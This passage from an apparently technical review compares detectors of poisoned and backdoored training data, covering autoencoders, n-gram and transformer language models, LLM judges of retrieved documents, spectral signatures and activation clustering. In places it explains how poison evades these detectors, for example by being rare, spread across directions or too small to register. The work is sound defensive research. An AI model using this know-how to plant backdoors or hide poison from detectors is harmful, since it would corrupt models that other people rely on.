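Shifting a share p of the examples by s gives the further direction a variance of p(1 − p)s², which here is 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 = 0.0891. This is between 1/12 (0.0833) and 1/11 (0.0909), so the poisoned direction ranks twelfth. The table shows each group's average error for different numbers of components. The last column gives the gap between the two averages in standard deviations of the clean error, assuming the clean features are normally distributed.

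| Components kept | Error, clean | Error, poisoned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

More capacity helps up to 11 components, because each component removes some ordinary variation from the score while the poisoned examples keep their extra error of almost 9. The twelfth component is the poisoned direction itself. Once the detector includes it, poisoned and clean examples have the same average error.

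The best capacity therefore lies just below a sharp drop, whose position depends on the attack. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the extra direction has a variance of 0.43 and ranks third, so the best detector keeps two components and has a gap of only about 9. If 0.1% are poisoned, the variance is 0.009, less than that of any clean direction, so the defender can keep all 100 clean directions without learning the poison. A larger shift also raises the extra direction's rank. At 1% poison, a shift of 10 puts it second. Rare poison is therefore the hardest for this detector to memorise, whereas a detector that relies on early learning does worst on it.

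### Memorising contaminated data

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, tracked how an autoencoder memorised anomalies during training. They trained it on handwritten zeros from MNIST, with twos making up 5% of the images. The encoder and decoder each had two layers of 1,000 units, with a 32-number code between them. At first the error fell much faster for the zeros, which were the large majority. After a few hundred passes through the data, the network rebuilt the zeros well enough that they caused only small corrections, and the twos, whose errors were still large, began to dominate training. By the time the network converged, after more than 4,000 passes, it rebuilt zeros and twos equally well.

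Beggel and colleagues argue that shrinking the network to leave room only for the majority would also make it rebuild the zeros less accurately. The defender would have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging zeros, and more anomalies would then fall below it. Beggel and colleagues make the same argument against stopping training early.

Memorisation does not explain all of the detector's weakness. In further runs with 1% twos in the training data, Beggel and colleagues tested the autoencoder on new images, once with twos as the anomalies and once with digits it had never seen. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal images passed as normal, was 0.69 in both tests, and 0.68 in both when the training data had only 0.1% twos. If memorising the twos had been the main problem, the detector should have done better on the unfamiliar digits. Some of the loss probably came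 from false alarms on new zeros, which increased as training went on.

Their own method repeatedly removes the examples with the most unusual codes, then trains the network to rebuild the most likely anomalies badly. With 1% twos, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94. But it used codes of only 2 numbers instead of 32, and a version with the short codes that removed no examples reached 0.91. Most of the improvement over the standard autoencoder therefore didn't depend on removing examples. That part of the improvement may have come from the shorter codes, or from an extra training objective that pushed the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution.

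Ley and Silva (2022), in *Lossy Compression for Robust Unsupervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, varied both network size and contamination. They trained autoencoders with 30 or 128 channels per layer, otherwise identical, on data from eight sensors on a pumping system in which the experimenters had induced faults. They mixed 0% to 25% unlabelled faulty data into the training set. The table gives the best F1 score for each network at the contamination levels where they list both. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

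| Faulty data in training | 30 channels | 128 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.790 | 0.669 |
| 1% | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 5% | 0.754 | 0.718 |
| 20% | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.620 | 0.629 |

Ley and Silva write that the smaller network consistently did better, but their figures show this only up to 5% contamination. The pattern doesn't look like memorisation of faults, which should have made the larger network's deficit grow with contamination. Instead the deficit was largest on clean data, and at 20% the larger network was ahead. Taken at face value, the deficit on clean data suggests copying. Chance may play a part, though, since it is hard to see why adding 1% faulty data should raise the larger network's score from 0.669 to 0.792.

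### Copying what it has never seen

In the PCA example, fitting the detector to only clean data would prevent memorisation, because the further direction would have no variance. But the attacker could shift examples along a direction that the detector keeps. Clean examples have a standard deviation of 0.30 along the eleventh direction, so a shift of 3 puts an example ten standard deviations from the average. A detector with 11 components rebuilds the shift exactly, so the shift adds nothing to the error. With 10 components, the gap in error would be about 22 clean standard deviations.

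Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this weakness is general. Let the columns of V be the k directions that PCA keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The detector turns an example x, written as a row of numbers measured from the average, into the code xV and rebuilds it as xVV<sup>T</sup>. Now take any point that is a combination of the kept directions, a = cV<sup>T</sup>. Because V<sup>T</sup>V is the identity matrix, the rebuilt version is

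cV<sup>T</sup>VV<sup>T</sup> = cV<sup>T</sup> = a

The error is zero however large the numbers in c are, so the point can be arbitrarily far from all the training data. This is true even when k is 1, so a linear autoencoder will perfectly reconstruct some extreme anomalies no matter how narrow its bottleneck is.

Most practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave almost linearly far from the training data. They commonly use ReLU units, which output zero below some input and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be a region where no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there.

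Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of two numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7. By searching the possible codes, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. The problem did not appear in every run and depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. The regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the data and reappeared after the next. Because the image came from a deliberate search, the experiment does not measure how often an ordinary anomaly would go unnoticed, but someone poisoning the data may also search deliberately for examples the detector misses.

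Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, found that one capacity worked best in more ordinary conditions. They trained autoencoders on robot-camera frames from simulated tunnels, a factory and the corridors of a university building. All training frames were normal, so the networks had no anomalies to memorise. They reduced each frame to 64 by 64 pixels and varied capacity by changing the number of neurons in the bottleneck. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random anomaly receives a higher score than a random normal example. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

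Adding neurons lowered the reconstruction error on both normal and anomalous frames. On all three datasets the AUC was highest at 16 neurons (0.82 for the tunnels, 0.90 for the factory and 0.74 for the corridors), where the network could rebuild normal frames well but not anomalous ones. Networks with too few filters in their first layer also did worse, because they could not rebuild even the normal frames. Mantegazza and colleagues compared the sizes on test frames labelled normal or anomalous. A defender facing an unknown attack has no such labels, so cannot find the best size this way.

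Some anomalies are easy to reconstruct because they are plain, such as the artificial mist in the factory. When the network scored small pieces of the full-resolution frames, the AUC for mist was 0.10, so a misty frame had a lower error than a normal one nine times in ten. The misty pieces had little contrast, and the network could reconstruct them easily. When it scored whole frames at reduced resolution, it could not capture the large-scale structure of the mist, and the AUC was 0.95. Reconstruction error depends partly on how complicated a picture is, so a detector that looks only for high errors will miss anomalies that simplify the picture.

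### Whether a bottleneck is necessary

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, found that an autoencoder can detect anomalies well without a bottleneck, although the evidence above suggests that a detector should have a short code. They removed the bottleneck either by making the code at least as long as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry information from the encoder's layers straight to the decoder. Such a network could in principle copy every input and detect nothing. But when the normal data were CIFAR pictures and the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, the best network with skip connections had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.696 for the best one with a bottleneck. The average AUC across five groups of datasets and five kinds of finite autoencoder was 0.866 with skip connections and 0.825 with a bottleneck.

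Lengthening the code without skip connections barely helped on the CIFAR task, where the best such network reached 0.699. This may be because the image models had a layer of 100 units just before the code, so a longer code could not carry more information than those 100 numbers. Skip connections bypassed that layer. A model with infinitely wide layers, and therefore no narrow layer, reached 0.771.

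Skip connections did not always improve detection. With pictures of clothing as the normal data and handwritten digits as the anomalies, adding them lowered a standard autoencoder's AUC from 0.986 to 0.912.

Yong and Brintrup suggest that ordinary training keeps these networks from learning to copy everything, even though they have the capacity to. They point to non-linearity, small batches and weight regularisation, but acknowledge that they have no proof. They also mention other researchers' finding that large autoencoders tend to output the closest training example instead of the input. That would help a detector trained on clean data, since an anomaly would come back looking normal and so have a large error. On contaminated data it could be harmful, because the closest training example to a poisoned picture may be another poisoned picture. Yong and Brintrup trained only on normal data,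 so their experiments could not have revealed this.

Ley and Silva's best detector combined a large network with an entropy bottleneck, which tightly limits the network's code by penalising the number of bits in it. When 5% of the training data was faulty, the 128-channel network with this bottleneck had an F1 score of 0.835, the highest of the networks they compared on single windows of data. An otherwise identical network with 30 channels reached only 0.642. Without the bottleneck, the larger network had done worse than the smaller one. A large network may therefore be an advantage if something else stops the code from carrying details of rare examples.

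*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) presents another way to block copying. Each unit in the model's code stands for a box, which is a range of values for every feature, and records how well that box fits an example relative to the other boxes. Examples that lie beyond all the boxes in every relevant feature get almost the same code however far away they are, and the decoder turns that code into something close to an average clean example. Adding boxes should therefore not make it easier for the model to copy such anomalies.

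The results fit this account. When Diop and Plantevit increased the number of units from 5 to 300 on three datasets, the AUC levelled off well before 200, and the reconstruction error on anomalies remained high. Contamination still lowered the AUC on seven small datasets. With 200 units, it was 0.833 when the training data were clean, 0.751 with 5% anomalies, 0.735 with 10% and 0.720 with 20%, so nearly three-quarters of the loss came with the first 5%. A design that prevents copying can therefore still allow memorisation. Diop and Plantevit did not vary width and contamination together, so we don't know whether a detector with fewer boxes would have done better on contaminated data.

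### Tests on poisoned images

Most of this evidence concerns accidental anomalies, such as unfamiliar digits, faulty pumps and mist, rather than data planted to change what a model does. Poisoned examples with the same backdoor usually share a trigger, which makes them easier to memorise. In the PCA example, all the poison shifts along one direction. If the same 1% were divided equally among ten directions, each would have a variance of only about 0.009 and would rank below all the clean ones. Experiments with varied anomalies may therefore understate the risk of memorisation. A trigger can also cover so little of a picture that it hardly changes the total error.

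*AutoDetect* describes a detector for such small triggers. Its developers trained an autoencoder on everyday photographs that they assumed to be clean, scaled to 320 by 320 pixels. For each new picture, the detector averages the reconstruction error inside every window of 25 by 25 pixels and takes the highest average as the score. It flags the picture if this score would be extreme among the window averages of clean pictures. Because the averaging is local, error elsewhere in the picture cannot hide the error from a trigger.

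The developers tested the detector on three sets of pictures. Each set contained every picture twice, once clean and once with a coloured patch of 25 by 25 pixels at a random position. The detector's AUC was 0.965 and 0.970 on two sets of everyday photographs and 0.941 on a set of military and civilian vehicles. For the vehicles, the developers reused the autoencoder trained on everyday photographs and needed only 99 clean vehicle pictures to calibrate the scores. Three anomaly detectors from industrial inspection had an AUC of about 0.5 on one of the everyday sets, which is no better than guessing. The developers think this is because everyday photographs vary more than products on a factory line.

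The results depended heavily on patch size. The table shows the AUC on one of the everyday sets for two window sizes.

| Window | 10-pixel patch | 15-pixel patch | 20-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 |
| 10 pixels | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.803 |

A patch 10 pixels wide covers only 16% of a window 25 pixels wide, so most of the average comes from clean surroundings. A smaller window slightly improved detection of the smallest patches but worsened it for larger ones. Choosing a window size amounts to guessing about the attack. The developers also doubt that the detector would work on poison that isn't a patch.

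The developers did not vary the autoencoder's size, so the test cannot show how large it should be. They also trained it on data assumed to be clean, so it had no poison to memorise. The test measured whether the autoencoder could find patches, and a patch does not always work as poison. When the developers used patches of this kind to attack a vehicle detector, with 20% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time.

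*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reconstruction on a wider range of poison. It used twelve backdoor attacks, including some with clean labels, on CIFAR-10, and nine of the twelve on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its detector rebuilds features instead of pixels. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and uses it to compute each picture's features. The detector then rebuilds those features as a weighted average of the features of 30 clean pictures from the same class, choosing the weights that give the closest match.

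The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so every reconstruction lies among the references. PCA has no such restriction, which is why it can copy points at any distance. The references are also known to be clean, so the reconstruction step has no poison to memorise, although the network that supplies the features was trained on the poisoned data.

Some clean pictures also have a large error, because 30 references cannot represent everything in a class. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a direction in which the errors of many pictures in a class are shifted together, as a shared backdoor might cause. They score each picture by its error along that direction rather than by the size of its error, and examine individual pictures only in classes where the shift is unusually strong compared with other classes.

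On average, the detector found more than 99.5% of the poison in each dataset, with false-positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. The table compares its recall with that of simpler versions, each with one part changed.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Rebuild from the average of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
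| Rebuild from the average of the five nearest | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Rebuild from the nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Score by size of error | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

The most flexible reconstruction did best, which suggests that flexibility is useful when the detector can use only clean material. Scoring by size did far worse, probably because it adds up the error over all features, most of which are unrelated to the poison. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the version that scored by size also flagged fewer clean pictures (less than 1% on every dataset).

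When poison is rare, even the full method flags many clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 with 1% *BadNets* poison, its recall was 98.2% and its false-positive rate was 1.02%, so about half of the flagged pictures were clean. Still, after Yang and colleagues removed the flagged pictures and retrained the network, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data.

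The detector also depends on the attack having a single target class, because it finds suspicious classes by comparing each class with the others. Without that comparison, recall hardly changed, but the detector flagged between 47% and 63% of clean pictures. Clean classes also have directions in which many errors are shifted together, so a search for the strongest direction will always find one.

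## Small and large language models compared as detectors

For text and code, the normality model is usually a language model, which estimates the probability of each token (a word, symbol or piece of a word) from the tokens around it, usually those before it. A larger model predicts ordinary text better, but, as with autoencoders, it may also predict the poison well, which would make the poison harder to detect. In some comparisons, much smaller models have detected poison far better than larger ones.

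### Deleting one word at a time

Most of these detectors build on a rule that Qi, Chen and colleagues introduced in *ONION* (2020). It uses GPT-2 to compute a sentence's perplexity. This is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so it is low when the model predicts the sentence well. ONION then deletes each word in turn and gives word i the score

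f<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>0</sub> is the perplexity of the whole sentence and p<sub>i</sub> the perplexity without word i. A word that doesn't fit has a high score, and ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold.

Qi and colleagues designed this method to clean the inputs of a model that may already have a backdoor. When tested on film reviews that each contained one rare trigger word, it removed the trigger from 76% of them and cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 40%. It also removed at least one word from 29% of clean reviews, but this did little harm because a classifier can usually still classify a review correctly when a word is missing.

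A defender who filters training data this way would discard the whole example, which loses more data. Qi and colleagues' counts imply a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 29%. If 1% of the data were poisoned, fewer than 3% of the discarded reviews would be poisoned.

### Adding up the evidence over a dataset

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that ONION's rule worked badly on code, because harmless tokens in a single example often scored higher than the trigger. But a trigger has to recur in many examples, so they pooled the scores. Their detector, KillBadCode, works as follows:

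1. Fit a 4-gram model to a small set of clean code (2,000 pieces are enough). A 4-gram model predicts each token from the three before it, using counts of the sequences in its training data.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of each suspect example, which is the sum of −log p over its tokens.
3. Delete each token in turn and compute the cross-entropy again. If it falls, record the size of the fall for that token.
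4. Add up the falls for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and discard every example that contains any of them.

Sun and colleagues tried this on four datasets of code with five attacks each. Recall was 100% in all 20 cases, and each dataset's average false-positive rate was between 1.6% and 10.1%. ONION used the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a 2023 language model for code. On every dataset, it flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones on average.

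For one attack, they also replaced KillBadCode's 4-gram model with CodeLlama or with CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model. Both replacements are transformers, networks that can use the whole example as context. The data were 21,854 C functions labelled by whether they contain a defect, and 1% were poisoned. The table gives the reported rates and times, and the counts and precision calculated from them.

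| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 219 | 824 | 21% | 20 min |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 131 | 14,115 | 0.9% | 6 h 33 min |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 219 | 20,092 | 1.1% | 21 h 18 min |

CodeBERT did worse than chance, since its precision was below 1%, the share of the data that was poisoned. CodeLlama found all the poisoned functions, but it also flagged so many clean ones that only 1,543 of the 21,854 functions were left.

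Even with the 4-gram model, about four in five discarded functions were clean. Sun and colleagues report a precision of 96%, but a figure that high would require roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean functions. Discarding the clean functions did little damage. A classifier trained on the remaining functions was 62.0% accurate, compared with 63.5% for one trained on the original clean data, and the attack no longer had any measurable effect.

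### Why the transformers did worse

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to context. The 4-gram model predicts each token from only three others, and its training data did not contain the trigger, so inserting the trigger makes the local predictions much worse. A transformer can use the rest of the function, so one odd token changes its predictions little. As evidence, they report average scores for individual tokens. Under the 4-gram model, the trigger scored 0.0490 and the next token 0.0039. Under CodeBERT, the trigger scored 0.0009 and ranked fifth, behind harmless tokens that scored up to 0.0038.

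A small difference of this kind could ruin the detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose each familiar token in a familiar context adds 2 bits to the cross-entropy, and any other token adds 10. In the 4-gram model, the trigger adds 10 bits, and so does each of the next three tokens, because the trigger is part of their context. The total is 40 bits. Without the trigger, those three tokens add only 6, so deleting it saves 34 bits. A transformer that can use the context before the trigger still predicts the next three tokens well, so deleting the trigger saves only its own 10 bits.

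Deleting the trigger from the 219 poisoned functions saves a total of 7,446 bits under the 4-gram model and 2,190 under the transformer. A harmless token that occurs in 15,000 functions and saves 0.2 bits on average when deleted would total 3,000 bits, so it would rank below the trigger under the 4-gram model but above it under the transformer. If the harmless token ranks in the top ten, the detector discards all 15,000 functions.

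In this example, the transformer still gives the trigger a far larger score per occurrence, 10 bits against 0.2. It fails because the rule adds up the scores, which ranks common tokens higher. Averaging the scores would put the trigger first, but would also raise the rank of odd names that occur only once. Sun and colleagues summed the scores for all three models, so they may have tested how well each model works with that rule rather than how well it recognises poison.

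The CodeLlama result supports the same conclusion. If its ten tokens had all been harmless, it should have flagged poisoned functions at about the same rate as clean ones, or roughly 203 of the 219. It flagged all 219, so the ten tokens probably included the trigger, along with some very common tokens.

The scores for individual tokens are also weaker evidence than they look. A fifth-place ranking should have let CodeBERT flag every poisoned function, but its recall was 60%. Several of the listed tokens are names from Java programs, so the scores probably come from a different dataset.

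### Training data and tokenisers

The three models also differed in their training data. Sun and colleagues trained the 4-gram model on a small amount of clean code but used the transformers as released, already trained on large collections of public code. The trigger was a short string that also occurs in ordinary programs, so it probably appeared many times in the transformers' training data.

In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.5% of the code used to fit the 4-gram model, and the model's recall on a code-repair dataset fell from 100% to 0.11%. Its low capacity gave no protection against contamination, because the trigger was now in the code it had been fitted to. The clean code doesn't have to come from the same source as the suspect data, however. When they fitted the model to clean code from a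 different collection, recall stayed at 100% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.50% to 3.81%.

The tokeniser, the program that splits code into tokens, also had a large effect. When Sun and colleagues replaced KillBadCode's usual CodeLlama tokeniser with CodeBERT's and kept the 4-gram model, recall on the defect data fell from 100% to 11.81% and the false-positive rate rose from 3.81% to 15.83%. Some of CodeBERT's poor result may therefore come from its tokeniser. CodeBERT was also trained to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides, so it is poorly suited to a score that adds up predictions from left to right.

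Sun and colleagues ran the cleanest test of capacity in this work, though it was narrow. They varied the length of the sequences that the n-gram model counts, from two to six tokens, and kept the training data and rule the same. As the sequences got longer, recall levelled off and the false-positive rate fluctuated. Four tokens gave the best result.

To separate these causes, researchers could train n-gram models and transformers of several sizes from scratch on the same small set of clean code, with one tokeniser, and then train them all again on a large public collection that contains the trigger string. They should test each model with both summed and averaged scores and report the trigger's rank among all tokens, which doesn't depend on a cut-off of ten. If transformers trained only on the small clean set still ranked the trigger low under both scoring rules, wide context would be the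 likely cause. If the 4-gram model did as badly as CodeLlama after training on the large collection, the likely cause would be the training data.

### Changing the size and the rule separately

Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, changed the model and the rule one at a time. They poisoned 5% of the programs in four sets of Python exercises with triggers made of statements that never run. They applied ONION's rule with two models, CodeGPT and CodeLlama, then used CodeLlama with a rule that works on whole lines. The table shows the results with each model's own tokeniser, with F1 scores averaged over two of the four sets.

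| Model | Parameters | Unit deleted | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 124 million | Token | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | Token | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | Line | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The larger model did slightly better here, but changing the rule improved the AUC about twice as much as making the model 56 times larger. CodeGPT's F1 of 0.09 is about what a detector would get by flagging every program. CodeLlama's F1 fell to the same value when Tsai and colleagues replaced its tokeniser with one made for Python.

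The line rule uses the same idea as ONION's rule, though it looks different. It scores a line by the average perplexity of all versions of the program that keep that line and leave out one other. The total perplexity of all versions is the same for every line, so a line scores high exactly when the version without it has low perplexity. The rule flags a program if any line scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average. Deleting a line removes much more of an inserted statement than deleting a single token does. A program also has far fewer lines than tokens, and the line rule processed 88 programs a minute, compared with 4 for ONION's rule with the same model.

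Tsai and colleagues did not try the line rule with CodeGPT, so a small model might have done nearly as well. Some of the test sets were also tiny. One had 164 exercises, of which about eight were poisoned.

### Counting words and labels

None of these rules looks at an example's label, although a backdoor in a classifier depends on a link between the trigger and a label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, built a detector from that link alone, without a language model. For each word and label, they computed

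z = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of examples that contain the word, q is the share of those examples that have the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. Words with a z-score more than about 18 standard deviations from the average for all words count as suspicious, and the detector discards the examples that contain them with the suspicious label.

If two labels are equally common and a trigger always occurs with the attacker's label, q is 1, p is 0.5 and z is √n. In a set of 67,349 film reviews, a trigger would have a z-score of about 116 if it appeared in 20% of the reviews, and about 26 if it appeared in 1%. An ordinary critical word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 90% of them negative, would have a z-score of about 25. With little poison, the detector may therefore be unable to tell a trigger from a word that really indicates the label.

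He et al. tested the detector on four datasets with 20% poison. When the trigger was a set of rare words or a fixed sentence, recall was 100% on all four. The false-positive rate was usually below 6%, but reached 24.6% for the fixed sentence in film reviews. When the trigger was a sentence structure, recall was about 99% on three datasets and 74% on news articles. Word counts can reveal a sentence structure because certain words tend to appear with it.

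The detector was also compared with filters that use a trained model's representation, including activation clustering and DAN, which compares each example with clean ones. The table shows recall for a sentence-structure trigger in a dataset of questions paired with sentences.

| Poison share | Word counts | Activation clustering | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 0% | 25.2% |
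| 10% | 99.5% | 75.3% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% |

When 1% of the training data was poisoned, counting words also flagged 20.6% of clean examples, so under 5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. But it cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%, close to the 3.9% for a model trained without poison. Attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time after either of the other filters.

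ONION did no better with GPT2-large, a bigger version of its original model. With 20% poison, attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time on average on every dataset. The comparison with word counts shows that a simple detector with the right information can beat a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters. It isn't a fair test of small models against large ones, because the word counts use the labels and ONION doesn't.

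DAN did better than counting words against the sentence-structure trigger in news articles. He and colleagues added counts of grammatical structures, which raised recall to 92.8%, but the remaining poison was enough to plant the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. DAN found 98.9% of the poison and reduced the attack's success rate to 5.8%.

A detector can also combine a language model with label counts. Yuan and colleagues added a label test to KillBadCode, and a check on whether a suspicious token can be removed without breaking the program. On the defect data, the false-positive rate for one attack fell from 14.88% to 2.04%, which raises precision from 6% to 33% when 1% of the data is poisoned. For the attack with the most false positives, the rate fell only from 23.43% to 14.41%. Recall stayed at 100% for both attacks, though poison that adds no unusual tokens may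 still escape detection.

### Asking a language model directly

A large language model can also judge a text when asked, without a perplexity score. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on poisoned documents that a system retrieves while answering a question. These documents are not training data, and the attacker wants to change one answer rather than the model itself. Still, spotting planted text is a similar task in both cases, and the models are newer than those in the comparisons above.

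Each test case had five retrieved documents. In half of the cases, two of the five were poisoned. The table gives the results on one set of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the AUC and F1, assuming the models gave yes-or-no verdicts.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Implied recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 84% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 100% | 92% |
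| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 61% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.70 | 99% | 85% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both larger ones, here and on two other sets of questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models rely too heavily on retrieved text because they have had more training in following instructions. That could explain why the 14-billion-parameter model missed more poisoned text, but it doesn't fit the 30-billion-parameter model, which seems to have flagged almost everything.

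Size also predicts performance poorly in this table. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did worst. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model belongs to a later generation than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones, which leaves only two models of the same generation, too few to establish a trend.

Ren and colleagues' own detector outperformed all four, with an AUC of 0.93 on the same questions. It is a linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes a language model's attention weights as input. These weights determine how much each part of the retrieved text influences the answer.

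## The case for rich representations with a simple rule

Ren and colleagues' detector applied a linear classifier to attention weights that a much larger model had computed. Several detectors of poisoned training data likewise apply a simple rule to features from a large network. A trigger may be almost invisible among raw pixels or words, but a network that has learned to rely on it must respond to it strongly, so the poisoned examples should stand out in the network's features.

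### Why raw pixels are not enough

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested the same rule on pixels and on features. They poisoned CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to the 5,000 in a class. Some marks were a single pixel. Their rule finds the direction in which the examples of a class vary most and flags those that lie far out along it. It failed on raw pixels but worked on the features of a network trained on the same poisoned pictures.

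A rough calculation shows why the rule fails on raw pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total variance is 192. Suppose also that overall brightness accounts for a fifth of that, or 38. A one-pixel trigger changes three values (red, green and blue) by at most 1 each, so the squared shift is at most 3. As in the PCA example, shifting a share p of the examples adds a variance of p(1 − p) times the squared shift. With 5% poison, that is at most 0.14. The variance from brightness is about 270 times as large, so the rule finds bright and dark pictures instead of poisoned ones.

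Brightness is a poor predictor of whether a picture shows a bird, but the trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so training tends to suppress brightness and amplify the trigger. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value of the network's features, which measures their spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

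### Spectral signatures

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the features R(x) that a late layer computes from each.
3. Subtract the average features of the class, R̄.
4. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred features as its rows.
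5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τ<sub>i</sub> = ((R(x<sub>i</sub>) − R̄)·v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. Repeat for every class and retrain from scratch.

A PCA autoencoder fails when it keeps the poisoned direction. Spectral signatures score examples along the first principal component and ignore the residual, so they work only when the poisoned direction ranks first.

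Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the average features of poisoned and clean examples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The gap between the groups contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along Δ. If

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

this contribution is large enough to pull v towards Δ. Some threshold on the distance along v then misclassifies less than a share ε of each group.

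The condition requires a larger gap for rarer poison, rising from 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. But the rule can work with a smaller gap. For aeroplanes mislabelled as birds, Tran and colleagues' statistics imply a squared gap about a quarter of the required value, assuming 500 poisoned pictures. The rule still removed all but seven of them.

The rule removed all the poison in nine of the 16 main experiments, and in the worst it left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures. After retraining, the attack's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than on a network trained on clean data. The rule also worked on a more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, it removed all the poison in 12 of 16 experiments and missed between one and six pictures in each of the other four.

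The sixth step produces false alarms by design. If a defender correctly expects 250 poisoned pictures, the procedure removes 375 from each of the ten classes. At most 250 of those 3,750 pictures are poisoned, so precision is below 7%. Removing all these pictures hardly changed accuracy on clean test pictures in CIFAR-10, but they would be poor evidence of who had planted the poison.

### Clusters and neighbours

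Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but divides each class into groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of that sign, but a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign and a sticker. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, reduced them to fewer dimensions, and split each class in two with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of poisoned examples were in a different cluster from the clean ones.

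K-means returns two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether the smaller one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three tests. The one that takes the least computation compares the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tended to split about evenly. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. In their data, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 separated poisoned classes from clean ones. The third test, which takes the most computation, retrains the network without the suspect cluster and compares its predictions for the removed examples with their labels. This should expose a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but would probably miss clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

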